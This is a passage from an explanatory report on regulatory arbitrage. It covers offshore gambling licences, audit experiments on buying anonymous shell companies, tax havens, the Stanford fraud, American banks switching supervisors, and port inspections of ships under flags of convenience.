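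If the Comoros government is right, more than 1,300 firms have bought licences that no state backs. The firms can still use them, because payment companies have to show that they did some checking before taking on a casino, and they can put an official-looking licence on file as evidence. Even a very poor licence can therefore stay valuable when the companies that ask for it don't check it carefully.

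### Alderney and Full Tilt Poker

A reputable licence did not guarantee an honest firm. Alderney, a Channel Island with about 2,000 residents, had a specialist gambling regulator whose licences Britain accepted. The regulator licensed Full Tilt Poker, then among the world's largest poker sites.

On 15 April 2011 American prosecutors charged the founders of Full Tilt and two rival sites with bank fraud and illegal gambling. Full Tilt stopped serving Americans but couldn't pay them back. Alderney suspended Full Tilt's licences on 29 June and revoked them in September. By then, the US Justice Department had calculated that on 31 March Full Tilt owed players about $390 million and had only about $60 million in the bank. Its owners and directors had received more than $440 million over the previous four years.

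Part of the gap arose because Full Tilt had lost the payment processors that collected deposits from American players but kept crediting those players' accounts. It credited about $130 million that it never collected. Players gambled with these credits and sometimes lost them to other players, who could withdraw real money. The American authorities had also seized or frozen some of Full Tilt's funds, which the firm kept reporting to Alderney as available cash. Alderney's regulator concluded that the firm had fundamentally misled it. A former chairman of Britain's Gambling Commission reviewed the regulator's conduct and largely cleared it.

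The regulator had relied on the firm's own reports of its balances. Checking with the banks would have revealed the shortfall, much as checking zondacrypto's wallets would have in Estonia. Alderney's reputation made its licence more useful to a firm in trouble, because players had less reason to ask where their money was.

PokerStars, the biggest of the sites in the American case, had also kept serving Americans after Congress tried to cut off payments to gambling sites, and its founder faced the same charges. But its licence came from the Isle of Man, which required it to protect players' money. It repaid its American players within weeks. In 2012 it bought Full Tilt's assets in a settlement with the Justice Department, agreeing to pay $547 million to the US government and $184 million to Full Tilt's players outside the United States. Full Tilt's American players did not start getting their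 money back until 2014.

The comparison suggests that a firm's willingness to defy one country's gambling law doesn't reliably predict how it treats customers' money. It doesn't prove that the Isle of Man's rule made the difference, because PokerStars was also more profitable and may have been more careful. But the rule did make players less dependent on the owners' character, as with FTX's exchange in Japan.

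### Malta's operators and foreign courts

Malta began regulating online gambling in 2004, the year it joined the EU, and its regulator has far more staff than Curaçao's or Anjouan's. It still licensed companies that Italian prosecutors later linked to organised crime.

In July 2015 Italian police arrested 41 people and seized assets they valued at about €2 billion in a case against the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. Prosecutors said the group had used the betting brand BetUniq, which operated under a Maltese licence and took bets through shops in Italy. The man who ran the business later gave evidence for the prosecution. In May 2017 police made more arrests in Calabria in a case involving Centurionbet, which also held a Maltese licence. In both cases the Maltese regulator suspended the licences only after the Italian police acted.

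Malta's licences plausibly attracted mafia-controlled businesses in particular. An Italian gambling licence comes with anti-mafia checks, so these businesses would gain most from a foreign licence that let them claim to be legal in Italy. But these are a few cases among hundreds of licence holders, and Malta was also the natural choice for any company that wanted to reach Italian gamblers from elsewhere in the EU, whoever owned it.

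Some people also run casinos from Malta under licences issued elsewhere. Investigate Europe's *Soft2bet Files* describes documents that appear to show Soft2bet, a gambling group that has won industry awards, and its partners operating 145 blacklisted websites from offices in Malta and Cyprus. Similarly, Terraform Labs had an address in Singapore but no licence there.

Unlike a crypto licence, a gambling licence from one EU member state does not automatically allow a firm to operate in the others. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Portugal, that a member state need not accept another's checks on gambling firms as sufficient. Maltese operators still served Austria and Germany for years without local licences, arguing that EU law entitled them to. Courts in both countries disagreed, and thousands of players sued to recover their losses.

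In June 2023 Malta's parliament added Article 56A, often called Bill 55, to its Gaming Act to protect operators from foreign judgments. Maltese courts must refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against a licence holder or its managers if it concerns gambling services that are lawful under Maltese rules. A player who wins a lawsuit in Austria can therefore collect nothing from a company whose money is in Malta. The European Commission opened infringement proceedings in June 2025, because member states generally have to enforce each other's civil judgments.

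The Court of Justice has since made it easier for players to sue. In January 2026 it ruled in the case of an Austrian who had lost money to a Maltese casino company with no Austrian licence. The company was insolvent, so he sued two of its directors. The court held that the player's loss occurs where he lives, so Austrian law generally decides whether the directors are liable. The ruling did not oblige a Maltese court to enforce a resulting judgment, so Article 56A remains an obstacle when the defendants' assets are in Malta.

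Until 2023, a Maltese licence was valuable mainly because of Malta's reputation and infrastructure. The 2023 law added protection from foreign creditors, which is worth a great deal to a firm facing thousands of claims but nothing to one that serves only countries where it holds a local licence. Malta, whose licence is fairly demanding, thus now offers a feature that appeals mainly to firms in legal trouble elsewhere.

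### Britain's change in 2014

From September 2007, a foreign company with no gambling equipment in Britain could take bets from British customers without a British licence. It could advertise to them only if it was based in the European Economic Area, Gibraltar, or one of four places Britain had approved: Alderney, the Isle of Man, Tasmania, and Antigua and Barbuda. Britain had not approved Curaçao, so companies based there could not advertise to British customers.

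All these licences gave the same access to British customers, so many firms chose among them on tax. Gibraltar taxed gambling profits at 1 per cent, with the tax capped at £425,000 a year, while Britain charged 15 per cent. In 2009 William Hill and Ladbrokes, two of Britain's oldest bookmakers, moved their online sports betting to Gibraltar. Neither was trying to escape scrutiny of a dubious past. The British regulator was soon responsible for only a small part of Britons' online gambling, which is a good reason to worry about such a system even when it attracts ordinary firms.

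The Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014 replaced the list with a rule based on where the customer is. Since 1 November 2014, anyone who offers online gambling to people in Britain has needed a licence from Britain's Gambling Commission. A month later, the tax also began to depend on the customer's location, so companies could no longer reduce it by moving to Gibraltar. Gibraltar's gambling companies challenged the licensing law in the High Court and lost.

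A home licence no longer gave a company access to the British market, and the strict rules applied to every operator legally serving British customers, wherever it was based. Many companies stayed in Gibraltar, Malta and the Isle of Man because they had staff and offices there and a home licence still helped them in other countries. Where a company was based now mattered much less to British customers.

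The Gambling Commission then found serious failings in companies that had held respectable foreign licences for years. In 2017 Gibraltar-based 888 agreed to pay £7.8 million, partly because a fault had let more than 7,000 customers who had excluded themselves from gambling keep access to their accounts. In 2023 William Hill's companies agreed to pay £19.2 million. They had let one new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. These cases show that a British licence does not guarantee compliance. We can't tell from them whether compliance has improved, because the Commission had no power to inspect most of these firms before 2014 and so there is no earlier record to compare.

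A British licence could also be valuable for reasons other than access to British customers. TGP Europe, a company on the Isle of Man, used its licence to run British websites for other brands, several of which sponsored English football clubs and made most of their money in Asia. The Commission told TGP to make major improvements and pay a £3.3 million penalty for failing to check its business partners and breaching money-laundering rules. TGP gave up its licence instead, as CMS's *Emerging money laundering and terrorist financing risks bulletin* reports.

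The 2014 law also changed the mix of firms that serve Britons from abroad without a British licence. Before then, a careful company could do this legally from Alderney or Gibraltar. Now it is against British law, so the careful firms have left that part of the market. As the simple model predicted, a host-market rule makes light licences nearly worthless, but only for firms that obey it. A casino willing to ignore the rule can still use a Curaçao licence to reassure payment processors and customers.

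One network of these casinos, which includes Velobet, MyStake and Goldenbet, averaged 2.3 million unique visitors a month from the UK between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Investigate Europe's *European gambling group linked to unlicensed online casinos in the UK*. The figure is an estimate of web traffic, so it includes visitors who did not bet. Most of the sites belonged to Santeda, which had a Curaçao licence, and many of them advertised explicitly to vulnerable gamblers.

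Estimates of the whole illegal market are less reliable. The British industry's trade association commissioned one in 2024 that put stakes at up to £4.3 billion a year, including bets made in person. The association uses such figures to argue against higher taxes and tighter rules. A total for stakes also counts the same money each time a player bets it again. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025) first examined how people come to use these sites. No comparable figure exists for 2013, when a casino in Curaçao could take a bet from Britain without breaking the Gambling Act.

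## Shell companies in tax havens and rich countries

Many of the companies that took out Estonian crypto licences, and many of those behind offshore casinos, were shell companies. A shell company has no real business, but it exists in law, so it can own a house, hold a bank account and sign contracts. Buying one takes hours or days and costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Most owners use them lawfully, for example to hold shares in other companies. But a shell company whose owner nobody can identify is very useful for hiding bribes, evading tax or getting round sanctions. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014) reports that 150 of 213 large corruption cases involved shell companies or trusts.

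The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, sets the international rule on shell companies. Governments must be able to find out quickly who really owns any company formed under their law. In practice, they depend on the corporate service providers that form and sell the companies, because police powers stop at the border and, in 2012, Jersey's company register was apparently the only one that recorded real owners. Providers are therefore supposed to verify who their customers are, with stricter checks when a customer looks risky.

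Tax havens attract foreigners' money with very low taxes, and they have a reputation for selling secrecy as well. If that reputation is right, they should be the easiest places to buy an anonymous company. Three political scientists tested this by trying to buy one in almost every country.

### The Global Shell Games experiment

For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in the consultants' names to 3,773 sellers of shell companies in 182 countries, found through web searches. Each consultant wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit his liability and keep his business confidential, and asked about the price and the identity documents he would need. Such a request doesn't break the FATF's rules, but a seller who offered a company without asking for identification did break them.

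The basic email came from a customer in one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Two other versions were meant to alarm the seller. In one, the customer lived in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan or Guinea, and advised on government procurement. In the other, he was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism, such as Yemen or Pakistan, and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Further versions added a sentence to the basic email, such as a mention of the FATF's rule or an offer to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers randomly assigned each seller a version, so any difference in the replies too large to be chance must come from the emails.

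Two people scored each reply separately. A seller was scored as fully compliant if it demanded a certified copy of a government photo ID, and as partly compliant if it asked for an uncertified copy. The other possible outcomes were an offer that required no identification, a refusal and no reply. Of the sellers that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, including 22 per cent that asked for none.

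Sellers in tax havens did much better than those in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compares the two groups using only customers from the eight low-risk countries.

| Sellers in | Demanded certified ID | Asked for uncertified ID | Asked for no ID | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
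| Tax havens | 36.5% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 33.5% |
| OECD countries | 13.3% | 14.3% | 13.1% | 46.6% |
| Developing countries | 9.6% | 16.8% | 7.9% | 55.5% |

The remaining sellers refused. Of the sellers that replied, about 7 per cent in tax havens offered to sell a company without requiring identification, compared with 25 per cent in OECD countries and 18 per cent in developing countries.

Findley and colleagues also calculate that a customer would have to approach, on average, 25.2 sellers in tax havens to get one such offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. They conclude that poor countries enforce the rule better than rich countries, but this depends on the measure. Compared with sellers in rich countries, those in poor countries made fewer anonymous offers, partly because more of them never replied, but they were also slightly less likely to demand certified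 ID. Tax havens ranked first on both measures.

No seller offered an anonymous company in eight of the jurisdictions that received at least 25 emails: the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Denmark, Israel, Jersey, Jordan, the Seychelles and the United Arab Emirates. The United States ranked near the bottom. Most American sellers ignored the emails, but 41.5 per cent of those that answered asked for no identification, and only about ten of 1,722 asked for certified documents. American firms that specialise in selling companies, as opposed to law firms, were more willing to supply anonymous ones than sellers anywhere except Kenya. Those in Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming, which do much of the business with foreigners, were among the worst in the country.

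When the researchers sent the sellers that hadn't replied a harmless question about whether they were still in business, more than 90 per cent ignored that too, which suggests that most weren't using silence to turn down a suspicious customer. Sellers probably wouldn't have asked for more documents later either, because none changed its requirements in 45 earlier enquiries that Sharman had followed to the final step. An American radio journalist repeated the exercise in 2012 by buying one company in Belize and one in Delaware, and only the Belize seller checked who he was, according to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*.

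### How sellers reacted to suspicious customers

The next table shows results for the main versions of the email, as a percentage of emails sent. The researchers ran a separate experiment on American sellers.

| Version of the email | No ID, international | Certified ID, international | No reply, international | No ID, US | No reply, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic customer | 8.7 | 18.9 | 44.9 | 11.1 | 72.6 |
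| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 15.2 | 53.6 | 10.1 | 78.2 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 15.3 | 58.1 | 5.7 | 82.2 |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 9.0 | 16.9 | 48.6 | 9.8 | 76.0 |
| Mentions the rule and penalties | 7.6 | 15.9 | 49.6 | – | – |
| Mentions the US tax authority | – | – | – | 7.6 | 79.9 |
| Offers to pay extra | 6.0 | 14.2 | 49.9 | – | – |

The apparent terrorist got fewer anonymous offers than the basic customer, but the apparently corrupt consultant got about as many. Findley and colleagues find it particularly worrying that sellers demanded certified ID from the consultant less often than from the basic customer. Most of that difference arose because fewer sellers replied to the consultant. Among sellers who replied, about a third demanded certified ID, whether they were answering the consultant or the basic customer. This comparison is rough, because the email's content also affected which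 sellers replied, but it suggests that those who replied treated the two customers much alike.

Offering to pay extra didn't clearly make an anonymous company easier to buy, although the researchers also conclude that sellers can be bribed. It reduced demands for certified ID from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent, but offers of anonymous companies fell too, possibly by chance.

Telling sellers about the FATF's rule made no clear difference overall, so ignorance of the rule was probably not the main problem. In the United States, mentioning the tax authority reduced anonymous offers.

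Haven sellers reacted more strongly than others when an email mentioned international rules. When it mentioned penalties, the share of haven sellers demanding certified ID fell from 39.8 to 23.6 per cent, apparently because fewer replied. When the customer said he wanted to do the right thing but still asked to remain anonymous, their refusals rose from 5.7 to 14.5 per cent. None of these additions had a statistically significant effect on sellers in OECD countries. Allred and colleagues take this as a sign that haven sellers know the rules and worry about breaking them.

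### Why havens became stricter

They say this is because rich countries forced the havens to change. In 1998 the OECD began a campaign against what it called harmful tax competition. In June 2000 it named 35 tax havens and threatened them with sanctions, and the FATF published its own list of 15 uncooperative countries the same month. By 2004 only five havens were still refusing to promise more openness and to share information with foreign tax authorities, according to *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006). The OECD had also criticised 47 of its own members' tax schemes, but no member country appeared on its list of havens.

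Small havens were easy to threaten because they had so much to lose. Laffitte reports in *The Market for Tax Havens* that offshore finance still provided a third of the Cayman Islands' tax revenue in 2020. Delaware also relies heavily on fees from companies, but nobody was going to blacklist part of the United States, and sellers of shell companies there rarely checked customers' identity. Depending on this income doesn't seem to make a jurisdiction strict unless somebody can credibly threaten to take it away.

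If this account is right, havens should have tightened their rules after the campaign started, and by more than rich countries did. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the written rules of 61 jurisdictions between 1990 and 2015. In 1990 almost none had strict rules. By 2000 most rich countries had introduced basic controls, largely as part of the American war on drugs, while most havens lagged behind. By 2010 havens generally had stricter rules than rich countries. The usual view of havens' laws was therefore accurate at the time of the blacklists, but stopped being accurate within ten years.

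The results for individual jurisdictions mostly fit as well. Five of the eight jurisdictions where no seller offered an anonymous company had been on one of the lists in 2000: the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Jersey and the Seychelles. But the Philippines, which had been on the FATF's list, finished close to the bottom.

This evidence is about laws. It doesn't show how sellers behaved before the campaign, because nobody had run the experiment in the 1990s. Written rules are also a poor guide to behaviour. The strictness of a jurisdiction's rules in 2010 explains about 17 per cent of the variation in how well its sellers complied. The FATF's own grades for countries are an even poorer guide. Allred and colleagues found that its grade on company ownership explained less than 4 per cent of the variation between sellers, and two other relevant grades explained almost none.

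### The repeat of 2020–2021

Findley, Gullo and colleagues report that the researchers repeated the experiment about ten years later with a larger pool of more than 6,000 sellers.

| Outcome, as a share of emails | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| No ID asked for | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Uncertified ID asked for | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Certified ID demanded | 9.7% | 5.6% |
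| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |

A customer had to approach about 11 sellers to get an anonymous company in the first round and 10 in the second. This small deterioration may not be real, because the researchers searched more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed. But there was no sign of improvement after a decade in which governments paid more attention than ever. The paper doesn't give separate second-round figures for havens and rich countries, so it doesn't show whether the havens kept their lead.

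The main reform of those years was the public register of company owners, which Britain and the EU promoted. Britain's register recorded what owners declared without asking for proof, so it accepted entries such as one for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identity only in November 2025. The US Congress passed a law in January 2021 that required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from this requirement.

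### Whether banks care where a company comes from

A shell company isn't much use for moving money until it has a bank account, so banks could screen shell companies. But if banks treat them the same wherever they are registered, a company loses little by registering in a badly regulated place.

In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) describe testing this with real companies. They set up companies in Britain, Delaware, California, the British Virgin Islands, the Seychelles, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, and in Australia and New Zealand for comparison. They also formed a trust in Pakistan and began registering a company there. They then asked each of about 5,000 banks for an account three times, and approached some 7,000 intermediaries that help companies open accounts.

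Banks answered 22.7 per cent of the requests. They were less likely to reply to the Pakistani applicants and more likely to refuse them. They also refused more often when the email insisted on secrecy. Otherwise, a company's origin made little difference. Companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles got somewhat fewer replies than those from Australia and New Zealand, but so did British and American companies. Banks were also less likely to ask companies from the two havens for proof of who owned them, even though these companies called for more care. In a survey, 116 scholars had predicted much stronger reactions.

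Banks didn't favour richer customers either. Raising the company's stated turnover from $500,000 to $30 million had no significant effect, so greed doesn't explain why they ignored risk. The published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), suggests that banks follow routines and treat all applicants much the same.

The test covers only a bank's first answers by email. A bank might check more carefully before it opened an account, or once money started to move. But about a third of the banks and intermediaries that asked for identification didn't specify that it had to be the owner's, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, so an employee's passport might have been enough.

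### Who the customers are

Both experiments measure how sellers and banks behave. They can't show how honest each country's customers are, because the researchers invented the customers or posed as them. A haven with careful sellers might still attract less honest customers than a rich country with careless sellers, for example because it taxes them less. Identity checks also don't stop a criminal who sends somebody else's passport.

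A criminal who mainly wanted anonymity had good reason to buy a shell company in Delaware rather than the Cayman Islands. The Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout had a network of companies in Texas, Delaware and Florida, and the son of Equatorial Guinea's president held his $35 million house in Malibu through companies in California. A place with low taxes can have strict rules on other things, so whether it attracts a customer depends on what that customer wants to avoid.

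Dharmapala and Hines find that tax havens score well on political stability, the rule of law and control of corruption, and that there are "almost no poorly governed tax havens". For a typical country with fewer than a million people, the chance of being a haven rises from 24 to 63 per cent as the quality of its government improves from Brazil's level to Portugal's. Prosperity from offshore business might itself have improved the government, but the result holds when Dharmapala and Hines predict the quality of each country's government from the origin of its legal system, which is usually much older than its tax policy.

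Their explanation is that low taxes attract little investment where investors don't trust the courts or the government. American companies' investments respond much more to tax differences between well-governed countries than to those between badly governed ones. This resembles Morrison and White's theory that good banks seek out a capable regulator. But the study's list of havens derives from 1982 business tax rates, and according to its footnotes, the study concerns business investors rather than individuals hiding money. A well-governed haven can still suit a tax evader, who also wants his money to be safe.

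In *Offshore Financial Centers*, Rose and Spiegel (2005) study how much residents of 69 countries held in shares and bonds in 222 others in 2001 and 2002. Allowing for distance, wealth, population and language, they find that countries on lists of tax havens or money launderers attracted more foreign assets, as did countries with better regulation. In a second test, on which countries become offshore financial centres, being on one of those lists was the only factor that consistently mattered.

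Rose and Spiegel infer that offshore centres exist to help people evade tax and launder money. This goes beyond their data, which measure the amount of money, not whether its owners were honest. They classify countries as money launderers using the FATF's June 2000 list, which named countries with inadequate laws and cooperation rather than those with the most laundering. They also find that offshore centres benefit neighbouring countries, whose banks face more competition.

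Changes in the rules provide more direct evidence on customers. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) uses leaked bank records to show that the clients most at risk of being reported closed their accounts before governments began automatically exchanging information about foreigners' bank accounts. At least some clients had evidently valued the secrecy. *Banks' tax disclosure, financial secrecy, and tax haven heterogeneity* (Eberhartinger, Speitmann and Sureth-Sloane, 2025) finds that after European banks had to publish information about their business in each country, they cut their number of subsidiaries in tax havens by about a third relative to insurers, which did not have to publish it. Some of those subsidiaries may have been legal but embarrassing.

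Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied reports of suspicious transactions by banks in the United States and concluded that lax banks and criminal customers tend to find each other. This supports the idea behind adverse selection, though for banks rather than jurisdictions. Together with the shell company experiments, it suggests that someone looking for a careless seller would do better to compare individual firms than to pick a country by its reputation.

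### Stanford International Bank

One haven did attract a crook who was already operating elsewhere. Allen Stanford, a Texan businessman, opened an offshore bank on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in the mid-1980s. When the authorities there began closing dubious banks, he moved his to Antigua, around 1990. It became Stanford International Bank and sold certificates of deposit that paid higher interest than those of American banks. It collapsed in February 2009, and an American court later sentenced Stanford to 110 years in prison for a fraud of about $7 billion. He had paid earlier depositors with later ones' money and spent much of the rest on himself and his other businesses.

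Allen Stanford's finance chief, James Davis, testified that he had started falsifying the bank's accounts in 1988, when it was still in Montserrat, so Antigua's rules can't have made the bank dishonest. Stanford's move to Antigua was a case of both selection and displacement.

Antigua then made it easier for the fraud to continue. In the 1990s its government let Stanford and his associates help rewrite the law on offshore banks. In April 1999 the US Treasury warned American banks to be careful with transactions involving Antigua. It withdrew the warning in 2001, after Antigua had improved its law. But Leroy King, who later ran Antigua's financial regulator, was taking bribes from Stanford. He vouched for the bank and told Stanford what American investigators were asking about it.

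American regulators also had a chance to stop Stanford, because his brokerage in Houston sold the certificates to Americans. Examiners in the Securities and Exchange Commission's Fort Worth office suspected fraud from 1997, according to the agency's inspector general, but the agency didn't sue him until 2009.

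## Banks, ships and listed companies that moved to a lighter regulator

Allen Stanford's moves show that a crook may look for a weak supervisor, but not how often banks move for that reason. American commercial banks provide a better test because they changed supervisors more than 2,000 times between 1977 and 2003, and researchers can compare the banks that moved with similar banks that stayed. Researchers can also follow individual ships, which keep the same identification number for life, and listed companies, whose share prices are public.

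### How an American bank changes supervisors

An American bank gets its charter, or licence to operate, from either the federal government or a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. A state bank answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A bank that switches between a national and a state charter therefore replaces all its main supervisors.

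To switch regulators, a bank applies to the authority it wants to join. That authority can refuse, but the old one traditionally had no veto. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, reports that approval typically takes 15 to 30 days.

The OCC and most state banking departments get most of their funding from fees paid by the banks they supervise, so they have a reason to compete for banks. When JPMorgan Chase switched from a New York charter to a national one after a merger in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27 per cent of its revenue.

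Honest banks also have reasons to switch. In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, Rezende (2014) calculates that the average national bank in his sample would pay the OCC about $56,000 a year, while the states he has data for would charge about $30,000. Most banks that switched in the years after the 2008 crisis were small ones moving from national to state charters. A law professor quoted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond says these banks found it easier to reach a state regulator by phone.

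### Ratings and failures after a switch

American supervisors give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (no concerns) to 5 (needs immediate attention). Banks rated 1 or 2 are considered sound. A bank rated 3 or worse faces more frequent examinations, often pays higher fees, and may be ordered to change its business. Rezende studied whether banks could improve their ratings by changing charters, using about 86,000 examinations from 1993 to 2012 of banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. In 386 of these examinations, the bank had changed charters in the previous year.

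Banks that switched charters received poor ratings less often than banks that stayed. Among national banks that kept their charters, 11.8 per cent of examinations ended in a rating of 3 or worse, compared with 6.3 per cent among those that had moved to a state charter. For state banks, the figures were 13.0 per cent for those that stayed and 3.1 per cent for those that had moved to a national charter. Banks already in trouble gained the most. About two-thirds of national banks rated 3 received a better rating at the next examination if they switched, compared with about a third if they stayed.

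Some of this gap could arise without leniency, because a new supervisor is supposed to turn away unsound banks. But when Rezende compared banks with similar accounts, sizes and previous ratings, switching still lowered the chance of a bad rating by about 7 percentage points for national banks and 9 for state banks.

Banks that look alike in the data may still differ in ways that only they and their supervisors know about. To address this, Rezende used differences in supervision fees, which lead some banks to switch supervisors for reasons unrelated to their safety. Rezende estimated that switching made a good rating almost certain. This result is less reliable than it looks, because Rezende's checks show that it comes mostly from the form of the statistical model and much less from the fees.

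Rezende then tested whether the better ratings were deserved. If they were, banks that had switched should have failed no more often than other banks with the same rating. Among banks with the top rating at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years were about three times as likely as the others to fail by 2012. Among banks with the second-best rating, they were about 50 per cent more likely to fail. From 1998 to 2012, after adjusting for ratings and accounts, 0.74 per cent of recent switchers failed each year, compared with 0.27 per cent of banks that had not switched.

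Without the adjustment for ratings, switchers still failed about twice as often as other banks with similar accounts, but this difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that switchers' ratings were too generous than that switchers were worse banks. There was one sign of adverse selection in the statistical model, where the hidden characteristics that made a bank more likely to switch also tended to worsen its rating. The banks that left were therefore weaker than their accounts suggested.

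A regulator can rate a bank too generously even when it isn't trying to win business. The OCC rated Vineyard Bank 2 before the bank switched to a national charter in 2006. An OCC official later said that the examiners hadn't known about steps Vineyard's previous supervisors had taken to deal with its problems. Silverton Bank also had a rating of 2 when it came under the OCC's supervision in August 2007, although OCC examiners had already found significant weaknesses. The OCC did not examine Silverton fully until June 2008, and then rated it 5. Both banks failed in 2009.

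Rezende's failure figures combine the effects of selection and of rules. A bank may have switched because it was already in worse shape than its rating showed, or it may have taken more risk once a new supervisor watched it less closely. He says his results don't show that switching causes failure.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) isolates the supervisor's effect on bank ratings. State and federal examiners take turns supervising many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank can't choose who comes next. Federal examiners lowered these banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Since the banks were the same, the difference must come from the supervisors. This difference may help explain why ratings improved when national banks moved to state charters. But Rezende found that ratings also improved when state banks moved to national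 charters, so lenient states can't be the whole explanation. Supervisors may generally go easier on banks that have just switched to them, or know less about them.

### Rosen's more favourable findings

Rosen counted 2,298 switches between the three federal supervisors from 1977 to 2003, and about 11 per cent of banks switched at least once. Unlike Rezende, he included moves by state banks between the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. He limited most of his analysis to banks that had not recently merged, because a merger can force a bank to change supervisors and distorts its accounts.

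Before they switched, these banks were about as profitable as banks that never did. They had slightly less capital (8.7 per cent of assets against 9.2 per cent) and slightly more of their money in loans, both of which suggest more risk, but they had written off fewer bad loans. Because the records predate the move, these differences reflect only which banks chose to switch, not how the new regulator affected them. On this evidence, the banks that switched were only slightly riskier than average.

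Five years after banks switched regulator, their annual profits had risen by 0.09 per cent of assets relative to similar banks, about a tenth of the average bank's profit. The whole gain came from switches made after 1991. Capital fell by about a twentieth, but Rosen found no overall rise in failures. Given their condition when they switched, 1.8 per cent of the banks were expected to fail within five years, and 1.5 per cent did.

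Rosen concludes that competition between supervisors was beneficial. In an earlier paper, *Is Three a Crowd* (2003), he suggests that supervisors specialise, and that a bank with a new strategy can improve its results by finding a supervisor that understands the strategy. Switching also lets a bank escape examiners who want a "quiet life" and discourage any change that would mean more work for them.

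One of Rosen's results is closer to Rezende's. The odds of failing within five years were about twice as high for banks that switched after 1991 as for other banks with the same profits, capital and loans. Rosen's explanation is that these banks became more profitable after switching, and so safer than before, though not as safe as their new profits would suggest. He compares their actual failure rate over five years, 0.17 per cent, with the 0.30 per cent predicted when they switched. But he counts only about a thousand switches of any kind between 1992 and 2001, so the actual rate represents one or two failed banks. Almost no American banks were failing at the time, whereas Rezende's data include the 2008 crisis, which is a much better test of which banks had been taking risks.

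### Countrywide and the limits on switching

In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, moved its bank from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings institutions and depended on their fees. The commission Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis found an internal Countrywide paper that described the thrift office's oversight of parent companies as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve's. Ten months after the move, Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to a takeover by Bank of America. It had made many of its worst loans before the switch, so the new supervisor can't have caused those.

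The federal supervisors tried to stop such moves in July 2009. Their joint council, the FFIEC (2009), stated that changing charters must not undermine "current or prospective supervisory actions". Under this guidance, a supervisor should reject a bank facing serious enforcement action elsewhere. It should consult the FDIC, and the Federal Reserve if a holding company is involved, before accepting a bank whose current supervisor has given it a rating of 3 or worse or plans to do so. The bank should keep its old rating after it moves.

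Congress went further in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. Section 612 prohibits a bank from switching between national and state charters while it is under a formal enforcement order, or a less formal written agreement, about a significant problem. The bank can still switch if its new supervisor has a plan to fix the problem and its current supervisor doesn't object within 30 days. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) gave examiners guidance on applying the section.

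Colonial Bank's case shows why the guidance also covers planned action. The bank changed supervisors in 1997, 2003 and 2008. The OCC rated it 2 in 2007 and was preparing to lower the rating when Colonial left for a state charter in 2008. It failed the next year. A ban that covered only banks already under an order might have come too late. The crypto firms that withdrew their applications when a European authority started asking questions also left before the authority had recorded a decision.

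### Open ship registers and port inspections

Every merchant ship on international voyages needs a nationality, which it gets by registering in a country. The ship flies that country's flag, and that country's law applies on board. The country is also responsible for the ship's safety certificates and the crew's qualifications. An open register accepts ships whose owners have little or no connection with the country. The three largest open registers, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, together account for more than two-fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage. Private companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registers.

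Owners of unsafe ships can choose a lax register, but ports also check ships themselves. Inspectors can board a foreign ship, compare its condition with international safety and pollution standards, and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. They apply these standards to every ship, even if its flag country has never accepted them. Port inspection is therefore a host-market rule, which a shipowner can escape only by avoiding the port.

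European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), an agreement dating from 1982. It ranks registers by how often inspectors detain their ships, in what have long been known as the white, grey and black lists. The method starts from the assumption that 7 per cent of inspections end in detention, and then allows for chance. For a register with *N* inspections over three years, the two limits are

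*Np* ± [0.5 + 1.645 √(*Np*(1 − *p*))]

where *p* is 0.07. A register whose detentions are above the upper limit goes on the black list, and one below the lower limit goes on the white list. With 1,000 inspections, 56 detentions or fewer are good enough for the white list, and 84 or more put a register on the black list. With 100 inspections, the limits are 2 and 12. A register with fewer than 50 inspections can't reach the white list even if inspectors never detain one of its ships.

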